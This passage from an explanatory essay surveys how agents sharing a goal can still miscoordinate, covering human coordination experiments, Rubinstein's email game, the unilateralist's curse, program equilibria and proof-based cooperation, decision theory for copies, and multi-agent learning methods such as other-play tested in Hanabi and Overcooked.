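A second experiment, with 90 people in three groups, made the best number harder to find. In the hardest version, participants had to solve 9<sup>*x*</sup> = 59,049 to learn that matching on 5 paid the most. Bardsley and Ule expected this to make people doubt their partners and choose lower, safer numbers. Between 46 and 50 per cent of each group still chose the best number. The participants then played with a computer they knew would choose the best number. Of the 90, 44 chose that number with a person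 and 44 with the computer, so much of the drop from 64 per cent was probably due to the arithmetic. Participants were still somewhat more cautious with people. Of the 35 who chose differently with the two partners, 26 chose a lower number with the human.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people coordinate by replying to random play. They are weaker evidence for team reasoning, because other theories also predict that people will choose 10. Colman and Bacharach proposed one called strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which a player chooses as though her partner will foresee her choice and reply to it. She chooses 10 because she expects her partner to reply with 10. A player would also choose 10 if she assumed that other people will do whatever she does, or if she asked what she and her partner would have agreed on if they could have talked.

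An individual with accurate expectations would have chosen 10 as well. About 64 per cent of the others chose it, so choosing 10 earned nearly 3 units on average, while choosing any other number lost money. But if the participants had been paired at random, both would have chosen 10 in only about 40 per cent of pairs. They had identical payoffs in every cell of the table and had read the same instructions, but they could not tell from this which kind of partner they had.

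### Knowing what the other player knows

Other experiments have varied what players know about each other's knowledge. Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, analyse experiments that Thomas and colleagues published in 2014. Each player could take a fixed payoff or try for a larger joint one, which they received only if conditions were favourable and their partner tried for it too. Thomas and colleagues found that people tried for the joint payoff more often when they could infer that the favourable conditions were common knowledge.

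Full common knowledge is hard to achieve, because no number of confirmations will produce it if messages can get lost. Krafft and colleagues therefore use a graded version called common *p*-belief, which replaces certainty at every level with a probability of at least *p*.

Suppose that a joint job is sometimes available. When it is, Ann and Ben each receive a letter with probability 0.9, independently of each other, and when it isn't, neither does. If both receive letters, Ann is certain that the job is available and 90 per cent sure that Ben has a letter, and Ben is in the same position. So whenever both have letters, each is at least 90 per cent sure that both do. This is enough to guarantee a belief of at least 0.9 at every level of "Ann believes that Ben believes", so neither of them has to think through an endless series of steps.

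Krafft and colleagues compared four models of how people might use such beliefs. In the first, players try for the joint option only when the level of common belief is high enough that trying maximises their expected payoff. In the second, they try for it with a probability equal to that level, so Ann would try 90 per cent of the time after receiving a letter. In the other two, players reason about each other to a fixed depth. The second model best fitted the data from Thomas and colleagues, which suggests that people respond to the degree of common belief and not just to whether it passes a threshold.

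The payoffs in these games were private, and this affects how much confidence a player needs. Suppose the joint job pays each worker 11, working alone pays 10, and turning up for the joint job without a partner pays nothing. A selfish player gains 1 by turning up if her partner does and loses 10 if he doesn't, so she should turn up only if

*p* > 10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

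An act-utilitarian also counts what her partner would lose by turning up alone. If he turns up, her joining him raises the total from 10 to 22. If he doesn't, her turning up lowers the total by 10. She should therefore turn up if 12*p* > 10(1 − *p*), that is, if *p*, the probability that he turns up, is above 5/11, or about 45 per cent. In games of this form, counting both players' payoffs always halves the threshold, so a participant who plays safe when she is 60 per cent sure of her partner may just be protecting her own pay.

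If each player expected anyone with a letter to turn up, the letters would leave two selfish players just short of the confidence they need, and two act-utilitarians with twice as much as they need. If each instead expected the other to ignore the letter and work alone, both should work alone.

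## What verifying an AI agent's goal does and does not settle

Ann and Ben's letters gave them evidence about each other, but neither could inspect how the other made decisions. AI agents may be able to come closer to doing so, because other programs can read the code and data they run on. Suppose that Whiff and Poof are AI agents, and that each can prove to the other that it assigns every outcome the value listed in the button table. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes "conflict", in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from "miscoordination", in which agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal. The proofs rule out conflict between Whiff and Poof, but the two can still miscoordinate.

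### Goal, beliefs, procedure and act

Whiff could try to verify four different things about Poof:

- its goal, which is the value it puts on each outcome
- its beliefs, including how likely it thinks Whiff is to push
- its decision procedure, which takes it from its goal and beliefs to an act
- its coming act, which is to push or not to push.

If Whiff verifies only the goal, it learns that Poof values the outcomes at 10, 6 and 0. Whiff already knew this in Regan's original example, and its best act still depends on whether Poof is more than 3/8 likely to push. Even if Whiff also verifies that Poof always chooses the act with the highest expected value, Poof's act will depend on what Poof believes about Whiff.

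| Poof's estimate that Whiff will push | Value of pushing | Value of not pushing | Poof's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4.8 | Does not push |
| 60% | 6 | 2.4 | Pushes |

If Whiff knows Poof's goal, procedure and beliefs, it can work out what Poof is about to do. But Poof may be reading Whiff's beliefs at the same time. Suppose Whiff thinks Poof is 20 per cent likely to push, and Poof thinks Whiff is 60 per cent likely to push. Whiff is about to hold back and Poof is about to push. Each sees what the other is about to do and switches to match, so now Whiff is about to push and Poof is about to hold back. If they keep revising at the same moments, they never match. If only Whiff revises, both push and they get 10. If only Poof revises, both hold back and they get 6.

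Verifying what Poof will do would tell Whiff exactly what to do. But Whiff can verify Poof's act only if Poof has settled on one, and Poof may not have if it is waiting for the same proof about Whiff.

### Two utilitarian agents can have different goals

Two agents that both aim to maximise welfare may still have different goals. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players both get nothing unless they agree on a concert. Suppose two AI agents are choosing for Bill and Rose. Bach is worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Rose, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. The agents could also toss a coin that both can see.

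| | Bill | Rose | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Stravinsky** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Coin toss (average)** | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that adds up welfare prefers Bach, one that looks after the worse-off person prefers Stravinsky, and one that multiplies the two payoffs prefers the coin. Only the first is utilitarian in the usual sense, but two agents that both add up welfare can still disagree if they measure it differently. If one agent counts each of Rose's units as three, it values Bach at 4 + 3 = 7 and Stravinsky at 2 + 6 = 8. If each agent then insists on the concert it prefers, Bill and Rose get nothing.

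Stastny and colleagues call this "normative disagreement" and note that it does not arise in common-payoff games. Proving that Whiff and Poof are in such a game would require comparing the values they put on particular outcomes, not just showing that both are "utilitarian".

Present methods do not provide such a proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, observe that an agent can often only question another from outside, or may know little more than which company or model family it comes from. An agent tested on some inputs may still behave differently on others. Tests are therefore most informative when the agent cannot distinguish them from real use, and researchers worry that models sometimes can. Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. If Poof always pushes when it sees Whiff push, it may want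 the 10, or it may merely be imitating Whiff.

### Knowing that the other agent knows

Suppose the proofs work, but the agents exchange them over a network that sometimes loses messages. Whiff may have verified Poof's goal without knowing whether Poof has received Whiff's proof, or whether Poof knows that Whiff has received Poof's. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows that such gaps in knowledge can prevent coordination even when each agent knows a great deal about what the other knows. Its example is closely related to the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals will win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture their messengers.

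In a slightly simplified version, Whiff and Poof could carry out a joint task on 49 per cent of days. Only Whiff can see whether today is such a day. If it is, their systems automatically exchange messages. Whiff's system sends one, Poof's confirms it, Whiff's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of going missing, so the systems send about a hundred on average. Each agent then either starts the task or chooses the safe option.

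Playing safe is worth 0. If both start on a day when the task is possible, each gets 10. An agent that starts alone, or on the wrong kind of day, loses 12, and its partner loses nothing. Rubinstein's argument then goes as follows:

1. If the task is impossible, Whiff plays safe.
2. If Poof has received no message, the task is almost certainly impossible, so Poof plays safe too.
3. Suppose the task is possible, but Whiff has received no confirmation. Either the first message went missing or the confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because Poof's system sends a confirmation only if the first message arrives. If the first message went missing, Poof is playing safe. Starting is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 12, or about −1.06, so Whiff plays safe.
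4. Suppose Poof has received one message but no reply to its confirmation. It is in the same position as Whiff was in step 3, so it plays safe, and the same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

The agents never start the task, even when each has received fifty messages. A more reliable network does not help unless it is perfect. If the day's conditions were common knowledge, both starting would be an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* also begins with the agent who has no message and must consider whether one went missing.

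However, the argument depends on each agent caring only about its own losses. In step 3, Whiff plays safe to avoid starting alone. If the message did arrive and Poof starts, Poof loses 12, but Whiff ignores that loss.

Now suppose that a match pays both agents *M*, that a mismatch costs both *L*, and that messages go missing with probability *e*. Starting when the task is impossible also costs both *L*. Consider a plan in which Whiff starts whenever the task is possible and Poof starts whenever it receives the first message. Whiff has most reason to abandon the plan when it hears no confirmation. The chance that Poof has the message is then (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*), and the chance that it does not is 1/(2 − *e*). Leaving out the common divisor, starting is worth (1 − *e*)*M* − *L* and playing safe is worth −(1 − *e*)*L*. Starting is better when

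(1 − *e*)*M* > *eL*.

With *M* at 10, *L* at 12 and *e* at 1 per cent, the inequality becomes 9.9 > 0.12, so it holds easily. The next table shows what Whiff can expect when it has heard no confirmation and Poof is following the plan.

| | Each agent bears its own losses | Both agents bear every loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff starts** | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| **Whiff plays safe** | 0 | −5.97 |

Whiff has the same beliefs in both columns, but it should play safe in one and start in the other. Poof also has good reason to follow the plan. If it receives a message, it knows that Whiff will start, and if it receives none, the task is almost certainly impossible. On days when the task is possible, the plan is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 12 = 9.78. Having Whiff wait for a confirmation would lower this to 9.68, because the confirmation would sometimes get lost and Poof would start alone.

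Sharing a goal makes coordination possible again but does not guarantee it. Always playing safe is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0, because if either agent started alone, both would lose 12. Even if Whiff knows what kind of day it is, that Poof has the message, and that Poof shares its goal, it still needs to know which of the two plans Poof is following.

### When agents with one goal misjudge the facts

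Agents with the same goal may also disagree about which acts promote it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, or it might help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, so the most optimistic scientist decides the outcome even though all of them mean well.

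If each of *N* agents has an independent chance *p* of misjudging a harmful act as good, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If any of five agents can carry out a harmful act alone, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as good, the chance that at least one will do it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The reverse problem arises when an act needs everyone's consent. If all five agents must agree to a good act, and each has the same chance of misjudging it as harmful, there is a 41 per cent chance that someone will block it.

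To compare remedies, suppose that the act is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and that each of the five agents judges correctly 90 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act goes ahead | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anyone who judges the act good does it** | 41% | Over 99.9% | 2.95 |
| **One chosen agent decides** | 10% | 90% | 4.00 |
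| **The majority decides** | 0.9% | 99.1% | 4.91 |

Five agents who each act on their own judgement do worse here than one agent would, even though together they have more information. Bostrom and colleagues discuss two other rules, which are to let one person decide (the tallest, in one version) or to take a vote. A vote makes better use of what the agents know, but they need a way to hold one.

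An agent can also allow for the curse without communicating. Its decision to go ahead makes a difference only if the other four have decided not to. If all five are following their own judgement, four of them must then think the act is harmful and one must think it is good, so the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful, and the one who thinks it is good should hold back. But if all five agents reason this way, nobody ever acts, even when they all think the act is good, and the average value drops to 0. If an agent knows that the others will hold back, it should follow its own judgement.

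Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent should act only if its estimate of the act's value exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of agents. In their model, the true values and the agents' errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The agents don't need to talk to each other, but each has to know that the others are using the same threshold.

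Verifying each other's beliefs could also help. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents who start from the same probabilities must still agree if their current probabilities are common knowledge. Five AI agents that met these conditions would all reach the same estimate of the act's value, so one agent's unusually high estimate could not decide whether the act is done. This would not help Whiff and Poof, who already agree about the value of every outcome.

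The 41 per cent figure also depends on the agents making their mistakes independently. Five copies of one model might all make the same mistake. If they always did, the chance that a harmful act goes ahead when each follows its own judgement would drop from 41 to 10 per cent, but the chance that it wins a majority vote would rise from under 1 to 10 per cent, because the extra votes would add no information.

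### Programs that read each other's code

Whiff might instead verify Poof's whole decision procedure by reading its code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs instead of choosing acts. Each program receives the other's code and then acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching programs while the other player's program stayed the same. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models play such games by writing Python programs that analyse each other's code.

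The simplest program for Whiff and Poof is "push if the other program's code is identical to mine, and otherwise do not push". If both players submit it, both push and get 10, so neither player could gain by submitting something else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program of this kind makes cooperation stable, because it does not cooperate with any program that differs from it.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it is also very fragile. If someone else writes a slightly different version, the two versions will treat each other as different programs. An extra space in Poof's code would reduce the result from 10 to 6, even though both programmers had the same idea.

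The worse outcome also remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is true of any equilibrium in which players make definite choices in the original game, however much access the programs have to each other. If Poof's program is "never push", Whiff's programmer can get at most 6, and gets it by submitting "never push" too. The programmers therefore face the same coordination problem in choosing programs that Whiff and Poof faced in choosing whether to push their buttons.

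Reading code does solve the problem if only one of the programs does it. Suppose Whiff's program reads Poof's and makes the best reply. If Poof's programmer knows this, they should submit "always push", which leads to 10, instead of "never push", which leads to 6. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always cooperated would be easy to exploit, but here Whiff shares Poof's goal and so has no reason to exploit Poof. The problem returns if each program tries to read the other's act before choosing its own.

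### Proving what the other program will do

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having identical code. In the button case, one such program, here called the cautious program, searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will push when paired with it. The cautious program pushes if it finds a proof and otherwise does not.

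Two cautious programs seem to be caught in Hodgson's circle, since each will push only if it can first prove that the other will. But they do push, provided the maximum length is large enough. Leaving aside the details about length, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Let *X* be the statement that both programs push, and suppose that *X* has a proof.
2. Each program will then find a proof that the other pushes.
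3. So both will push, and *X* is true.
4. The programs' proof system can itself carry out steps 1 to 3, so it can prove "if *X* has a proof, then *X* is true".
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement.
6. So *X* does have a proof. Both programs find it, and both push.

The programs avoid the circularity because each has the other's code, so neither needs evidence about the other's expectations. One premise of the proof is that the two searches depend on each other.

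Another programmer might prefer a trusting program, which searches for a proof that the other program will *not* push, and pushes unless it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by proving what happens when a cautious program meets a trusting one, and checked the result by computer in the proof language Lean. Their argument, applied to the buttons, uses the fact that exchanging "push" and "not push" throughout turns the cautious program into the trusting one. The same exchange turns any proof about the two programs into another proof of the same length, so their searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeed, the cautious program pushes and the trusting program doesn't. If both fail, the reverse happens. Either way, exactly one of them pushes. It must be the trusting program, because the cautious program would push only if it found a proof that the trusting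 program also pushes, which would be false.

The exchange also shows that two trusting programs must both hold back, since two cautious programs both push. Each trusting program holds back because it has found a proof that the other will.

| | Poof's program is cautious | Poof's program is trusting |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff's program is cautious** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff's program is trusting** | 0 | 6 |

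These are the same numbers as in the original button table. Each program is a sensible attempt to coordinate, and each programmer can know that the other wants the 10, but they still need to choose the same kind of program. "Always push" would be a better choice against either of these programs, since both respond by pushing, but it would get 0 against "never push".

Two agents who follow Regan's procedure P have to stop checking each other after the same round, and P does not determine which round that is. Proof searches avoid this problem, because each cautious program stops at its own maximum proof length, and the two maximums can differ. If Whiff's maximum is too short for it to find a proof, Whiff does not push. Poof then cannot prove that Whiff will push, because that is false, so Poof does not push either. They get 6, which is less than they could have had but better than a mismatch.

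### Running the other program

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program could instead run its partner's code and check the output. But if Whiff's program begins by running Poof's, and Poof's begins by running Whiff's, neither will finish.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple solution. With some small probability, say 5 per cent, the program pushes without simulating its partner. Otherwise it simulates its partner and copies the result. If Whiff and Poof both use this program, Whiff may simulate Poof, which simulates Whiff, and so on. After 19 simulations on average, the chain ends with a program that pushes without simulating its partner. Every earlier program in the chain copies the push, so Whiff pushes, and Poof pushes for the same reason.

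The 5 per cent has the effect Singer wanted from a slight tendency to believe what people say. It is a small push in one direction that determines the result. But a programmer has to choose the direction, and the program would work equally well if its default were to hold back.

| Whiff's default | Poof's default | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Push | 10 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 6 |
| Push | Hold back | About 4 |

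In the last row, Whiff pushes about 51 per cent of the time and Poof about 49 per cent. Their choices are independent because each runs its own simulations with its own random numbers, so they match only half the time and do worse than if they had never pushed.

Programs with little code in common can still be compatible. Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a simulating program of this kind and a program that searches for proofs cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But both of those programs are designed to cooperate, and two reasonable designs can also fail together, as the example of the trusting program shows.

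With three or more agents, simulations can multiply and may never end. If each of three programs runs both of the others 95 per cent of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, which leads to more than 600 by the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list fixes the number of levels in advance, and each simulation receives a shortened version of it. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulating programs cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can. To use this method, the agents need a common source of randomness as well as a common goal.

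### Agents that can watch each other and adjust

If the agents can press their buttons many times, they may not need to predict each other. Engineers sometimes use log-linear learning, where one randomly chosen agent at a time looks at what the others are doing and reconsiders its own act. It chooses each act with a probability proportional to e<sup>β*u*</sup>, where *u* is the value of the resulting outcome and β determines how strongly the agent favours better outcomes. It usually does what is best given the others' acts, but occasionally tries something worse.

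Suppose β is 1 and neither Whiff nor Poof is pushing. The agent that reconsiders will push with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>6</sup>), or about one in 400. About half the time, its partner reconsiders next and pushes too. Once both are pushing, an agent that reconsiders will stop with a probability of about one in 22,000. In the long run, they both push about 98 per cent of the time. Verifying that Poof follows this rule would therefore give Whiff good reason to expect the better outcome eventually. But reaching it from the worse one takes about 800 reconsiderations on average, so the rule doesn't help with a decision they make only once.

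The rule also requires the agents to see what the others are doing. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) proves that the best outcome can become unstable when one agent can no longer see another's acts and has to substitute an estimate of its own payoff. This can happen even if all the agents have identical payoffs and the hidden agent's acts hardly affect them, and no general way of making the estimate prevents it. But the best outcomes remain stable if *every* agent loses sight of the same unimportant agent, because they are then all ignoring the same thing, whereas a single agent with its own estimate is in effect pursuing a slightly different goal from the rest.

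### Whether copies may treat their choices as linked

As Hammond and colleagues point out, AI systems are easy to duplicate. Suppose Whiff and Poof are identical copies that receive the same inputs and use no random numbers. They will do the same thing, so they cannot get 0. Whiff might conclude that it is choosing between 10 and 6, and should push. Regan rejected this argument for two separate people. It is much stronger for copies, but decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound.

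According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about, and treat everything it can't influence as fixed. David Lewis and Allan Gibbard, who defended act-utilitarian agreements against Hodgson, helped develop this theory. Whiff's push does not cause Poof to push, even if Poof is a copy. Whiff should therefore apply the usual 3/8 threshold, and two copies that start out pessimistic will get 6.

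Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that it would be best to learn it had done. If Whiff learned that it had pushed, it could be certain that Poof had too, and that they had got 10. If it learned that it had held back, it could be certain that they had got 6. So Whiff should push, even though pushing has no effect on Poof.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, gives the same answer for another reason. An agent following it chooses the best output for its decision procedure, taking into account everywhere that procedure is running. Whiff and Poof are running the same procedure, so they get 10 if it outputs "push" and 6 if it outputs "do not push".

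The dispute is sharper in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent who follows causal decision theory will defect even against its own copy, because defecting is better whatever the copy does. In the button case, causal decision theory allows both copies to push if each expects the other to. An act-utilitarian who treats the choices as linked is therefore only selecting between two patterns of action that act-utilitarianism already permits.

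The argument gets weaker as the agents become less alike. Suppose Whiff thinks Poof is 80 per cent likely to match whichever act Whiff chooses. Pushing then has an expected value of 8 and holding back 4.8, so evidential decision theory still recommends pushing. But if most agents of this type hold back, Whiff might think Poof is only 50 per cent likely to push if Whiff pushes, and 95 per cent likely to hold back if Whiff holds back. Pushing is then worth 5 and holding back 5.7, so the theory recommends holding back. Functional decision theory has a different difficulty, because there is no agreed test for when two different programs count as running the same procedure.

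Sharing a goal is also not enough if the agents follow different decision theories. Suppose Whiff treats the choices as linked and pushes, while Poof follows causal decision theory and thinks Whiff is only 25 per cent likely to push. Poof will then hold back, so they will get 0. Whiff needs to know how Poof makes decisions before it can use its own decision as evidence of Poof's.

This controversy doesn't affect programs that read each other's code. If Poof's program pushes only when it reads a copy of itself, then submitting a copy of that program for Whiff causes Poof to push. A programmer who accepts causal decision theory therefore has as good a reason to submit it as anyone else. The decision theories disagree only about cases where the copies choose without responding to each other.

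Another advantage of copies is that they would match even if pushing and holding back were equally good, because their shared code selects the same act for both. However, copies that always act alike cannot divide a task between them. In Regan's example where the best outcome requires exactly one agent to push, they can get 3 but never 4. To get 4, they would need some difference between them, such as serial numbers, and a rule in their shared code that the agent with the lower number pushes. Two agents trained for the same goal by different developers might both have rules for using serial numbers, but one rule might assign the task to the lower number and the other to the higher.

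## Coordination tests with AI agents that share a reward

Experimenters have often put AI agents in the position of the two agents with conflicting rules for serial numbers. They give the agents a shared reward, let each learn to earn it well with a familiar partner, and then test each agent with an unfamiliar one.

### What counts as miscoordination

Hammond and colleagues count a failure as miscoordination only if the agents have the same clear objective. This means that the agents value the possible results alike, as members of a relay team do. Two sprinters who both want the gold medal do not, since each wants to be the one who wins it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination mainly where one person or company sets several agents to work on one task. It can also arise where interests nearly coincide, as with two self-driving cars on the same road, which both stand to lose far more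 from a crash than either could gain by getting slightly ahead.

One cause of failed coordination is that agents learn strategies that work well with some partners and clash with others. This matters much less in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a certain average result whatever the opponent does. A programmer can therefore perfect the strategy without knowing who the opponent will be. In Whiff and Poof's game, pushing has no such guarantee, because its result depends on what the other player does. Agents that learn together may also be unable to tell whose act produced a good or bad result. Agents that meet only briefly may not have time to adjust to each other.

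Hammond and colleagues demonstrated a clash of strategies with GPT-3.5, a language model now several years old. They trained one copy to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. A pair of models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. Each model had learned a rule that works well when all drivers follow it.

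### Learning together in the climbing game

In 1998, the computer scientists Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied whether agents could find a good joint plan by trial and error. In their "climbing game", two agents each choose one of three acts and receive the same payoff.

| | Poof: A | Poof: B | Poof: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whiff: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Whiff: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Whiff: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

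The best result is 11, but simple learners tend to miss it:

1. At first both agents try acts at random. Against a random partner, Whiff averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. Poof averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both come to prefer C, which gives them 5.
2. While Poof keeps choosing C, Whiff discovers that B pays 6, and switches.
3. While Whiff keeps choosing B, Poof discovers that B pays 7, and switches too.
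4. Whenever either now tries A alone, both lose 30, so they stay at 7.

If Whiff expects Poof to choose either A or B, A is the better act for Whiff only when the probability that Poof chooses A is above 37/78, or about 47 per cent. Each agent's experience suggests that the other almost never chooses A. The agents have raised their shared reward from 5 to 7 by changing one at a time, but they can reach 11 only by changing together.

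In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed a better learning rule that solves this game. Each learner judges an act by the best result it has ever produced and attributes worse results to the partner's experiments. The best result from A is 11, so both agents choose A. The rule in effect builds payoff dominance into the learner, and it works well when chance plays no part in the payoffs.

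Some widely used training methods still get stuck on poor plans in harder games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Bob's lever releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Alice can see which, and decides whether to jump. Bob sees only whether she jumps, and then decides whether to pull the lever. Alice should clearly jump only for the trampoline, and Bob should pull only if she jumps. Earlier work found that two standard methods, MAPPO and QMIX, usually settle on Alice never jumping and Bob never pulling. Language models that planned both roles by reasoning about the rules found the better plan. They could consider changing Alice's and Bob's behaviour together, which an agent adjusting only its own acts cannot do.

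### The lever game

Two agents that have found the best plan together may still do badly with other partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a payoff only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

Agents that practise together soon agree on one of the nine better levers and always get 1. Another pair, practising elsewhere, may agree on a different one. If each of two strangers picks one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and get about 0.11 on average. If both pull the odd lever, they get 0.9. Let *s* be the probability that a stranger pulls the odd lever, and suppose that strangers otherwise pick at random. Pulling the odd lever is better when

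0.9*s* > (1 − *s*)/9, that is, when *s* > 1/9.1, or about 11 per cent.

People in Bardsley's experiments gave up a little money for the same reason. Ordinary training never teaches an agent to accept a smaller reward in this way, because the odd lever is worse when the agent's partner is familiar.

Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play, which randomly relabels the game for one partner before each round. The lever that one agent sees as number 3 may be number 7 for the other, so a habit of pulling number 3 doesn't help them coordinate. The odd lever gives a reward of 0.9 under every relabelling, and the agents learn to pull it. In other games, the method relabels whatever the designer could swap without affecting the rewards, such as the colours of a set of cards.

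Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other cannot do better than to use it too, provided that the labels carry no information. But an other-play agent gets no reward with a partner trained to pull lever 3, so designers need to use compatible training methods, much as programmers had to choose compatible programs. The designers' problem is easier than the agents', since designers can agree on a method before they know which games their agents will play. But if all ten levers give a reward of 1, other-play can do no better than random choice.

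Designers who agree on a method may still program it differently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences hurt coordination in the cooperative game Yokai. They wrote 22 versions of other-play, trained eight agents with each, and discarded eleven versions whose agents played poorly even with the partners they had trained with. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 with separately trained agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. The programming differences had almost no effect, although a single team wrote all the versions and chose what to vary.

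### Hanabi and Overcooked

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to build a stack in each of five colours, playing the cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player may spend one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, which requires a convention.

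Researchers call a test with an agent's training partner "self-play" and a test with a separately trained partner "cross-play". Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by each of four methods: an existing method called SAD, SAD with other-play, SAD with a task of predicting which cards are playable, and SAD with both additions.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
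| **SAD with other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **SAD with the prediction task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Every agent in the table had trained for the same score and played almost perfectly with its usual partner. In one badly matched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

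The size of the drop depends on how different the partners are. The agents in the table differed in both their neural network design and their random starting points. An earlier self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their starting points. In a test by Hu and colleagues, twenty people averaged 9.15 points with that agent and 15.75 with the best agent trained by other-play.

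Agents trained separately find it harder to coordinate in three-player games. According to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), other-play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but only 17.36 when all three came from separate training runs. The paper's own method made the gap between self-play and cross-play much smaller by training agents to interpret each hint as though the partner had been acting at random, so that they rely on what the hint literally shows.

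A simpler technique has since overtaken these specialised methods. Standard training often includes a small bonus for keeping an agent's choices random, which encourages it to explore. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, made this bonus much larger than usual. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable act. Their example is a game in which both players receive the number in the table:

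| | First act | Second act | Third act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First act** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second act** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third act** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary learners settle on either the first or the second act. They get 2 with their own partner but average 0 with strangers, because half of the strangers have settled on the other act. If a partner is still choosing at random, the first two acts are worth only 1/3 each on average, and the third is worth 1. A large bonus keeps both partners choosing at random long enough to favour the third act, which gives them 1 with anybody.

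Forkel and colleagues proved that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of this training leads to the same behaviour wherever it starts. In practice, separately trained agents did almost as well with each other as with the partners they had trained with, both in Hanabi and in Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen. Hayler and colleagues reported resulting Hanabi scores above 24.

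But agents can be perfectly compatible and still do badly. In Regan's altered button table, the outcome is worth 5 if only Whiff pushes. With a very large bonus, each agent learns while its partner pushes about half the time, so Whiff learns to push and Poof learns not to. They get 5 with each other and with any stranger trained the same way, although both of the stable patterns are better. Forkel and colleagues also found that, in Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all the agents behave alike made them play extremely badly.

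### Language models and the cat behind the wall

Language models can often coordinate by sending each other messages in plain language. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same goal have no reason to lie, so one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. The agents must still recognise that they need to coordinate, and they must interpret the words as referring to the same acts. They cannot send messages if they have no channel or no time, and the experiments in this section mostly concern such cases.

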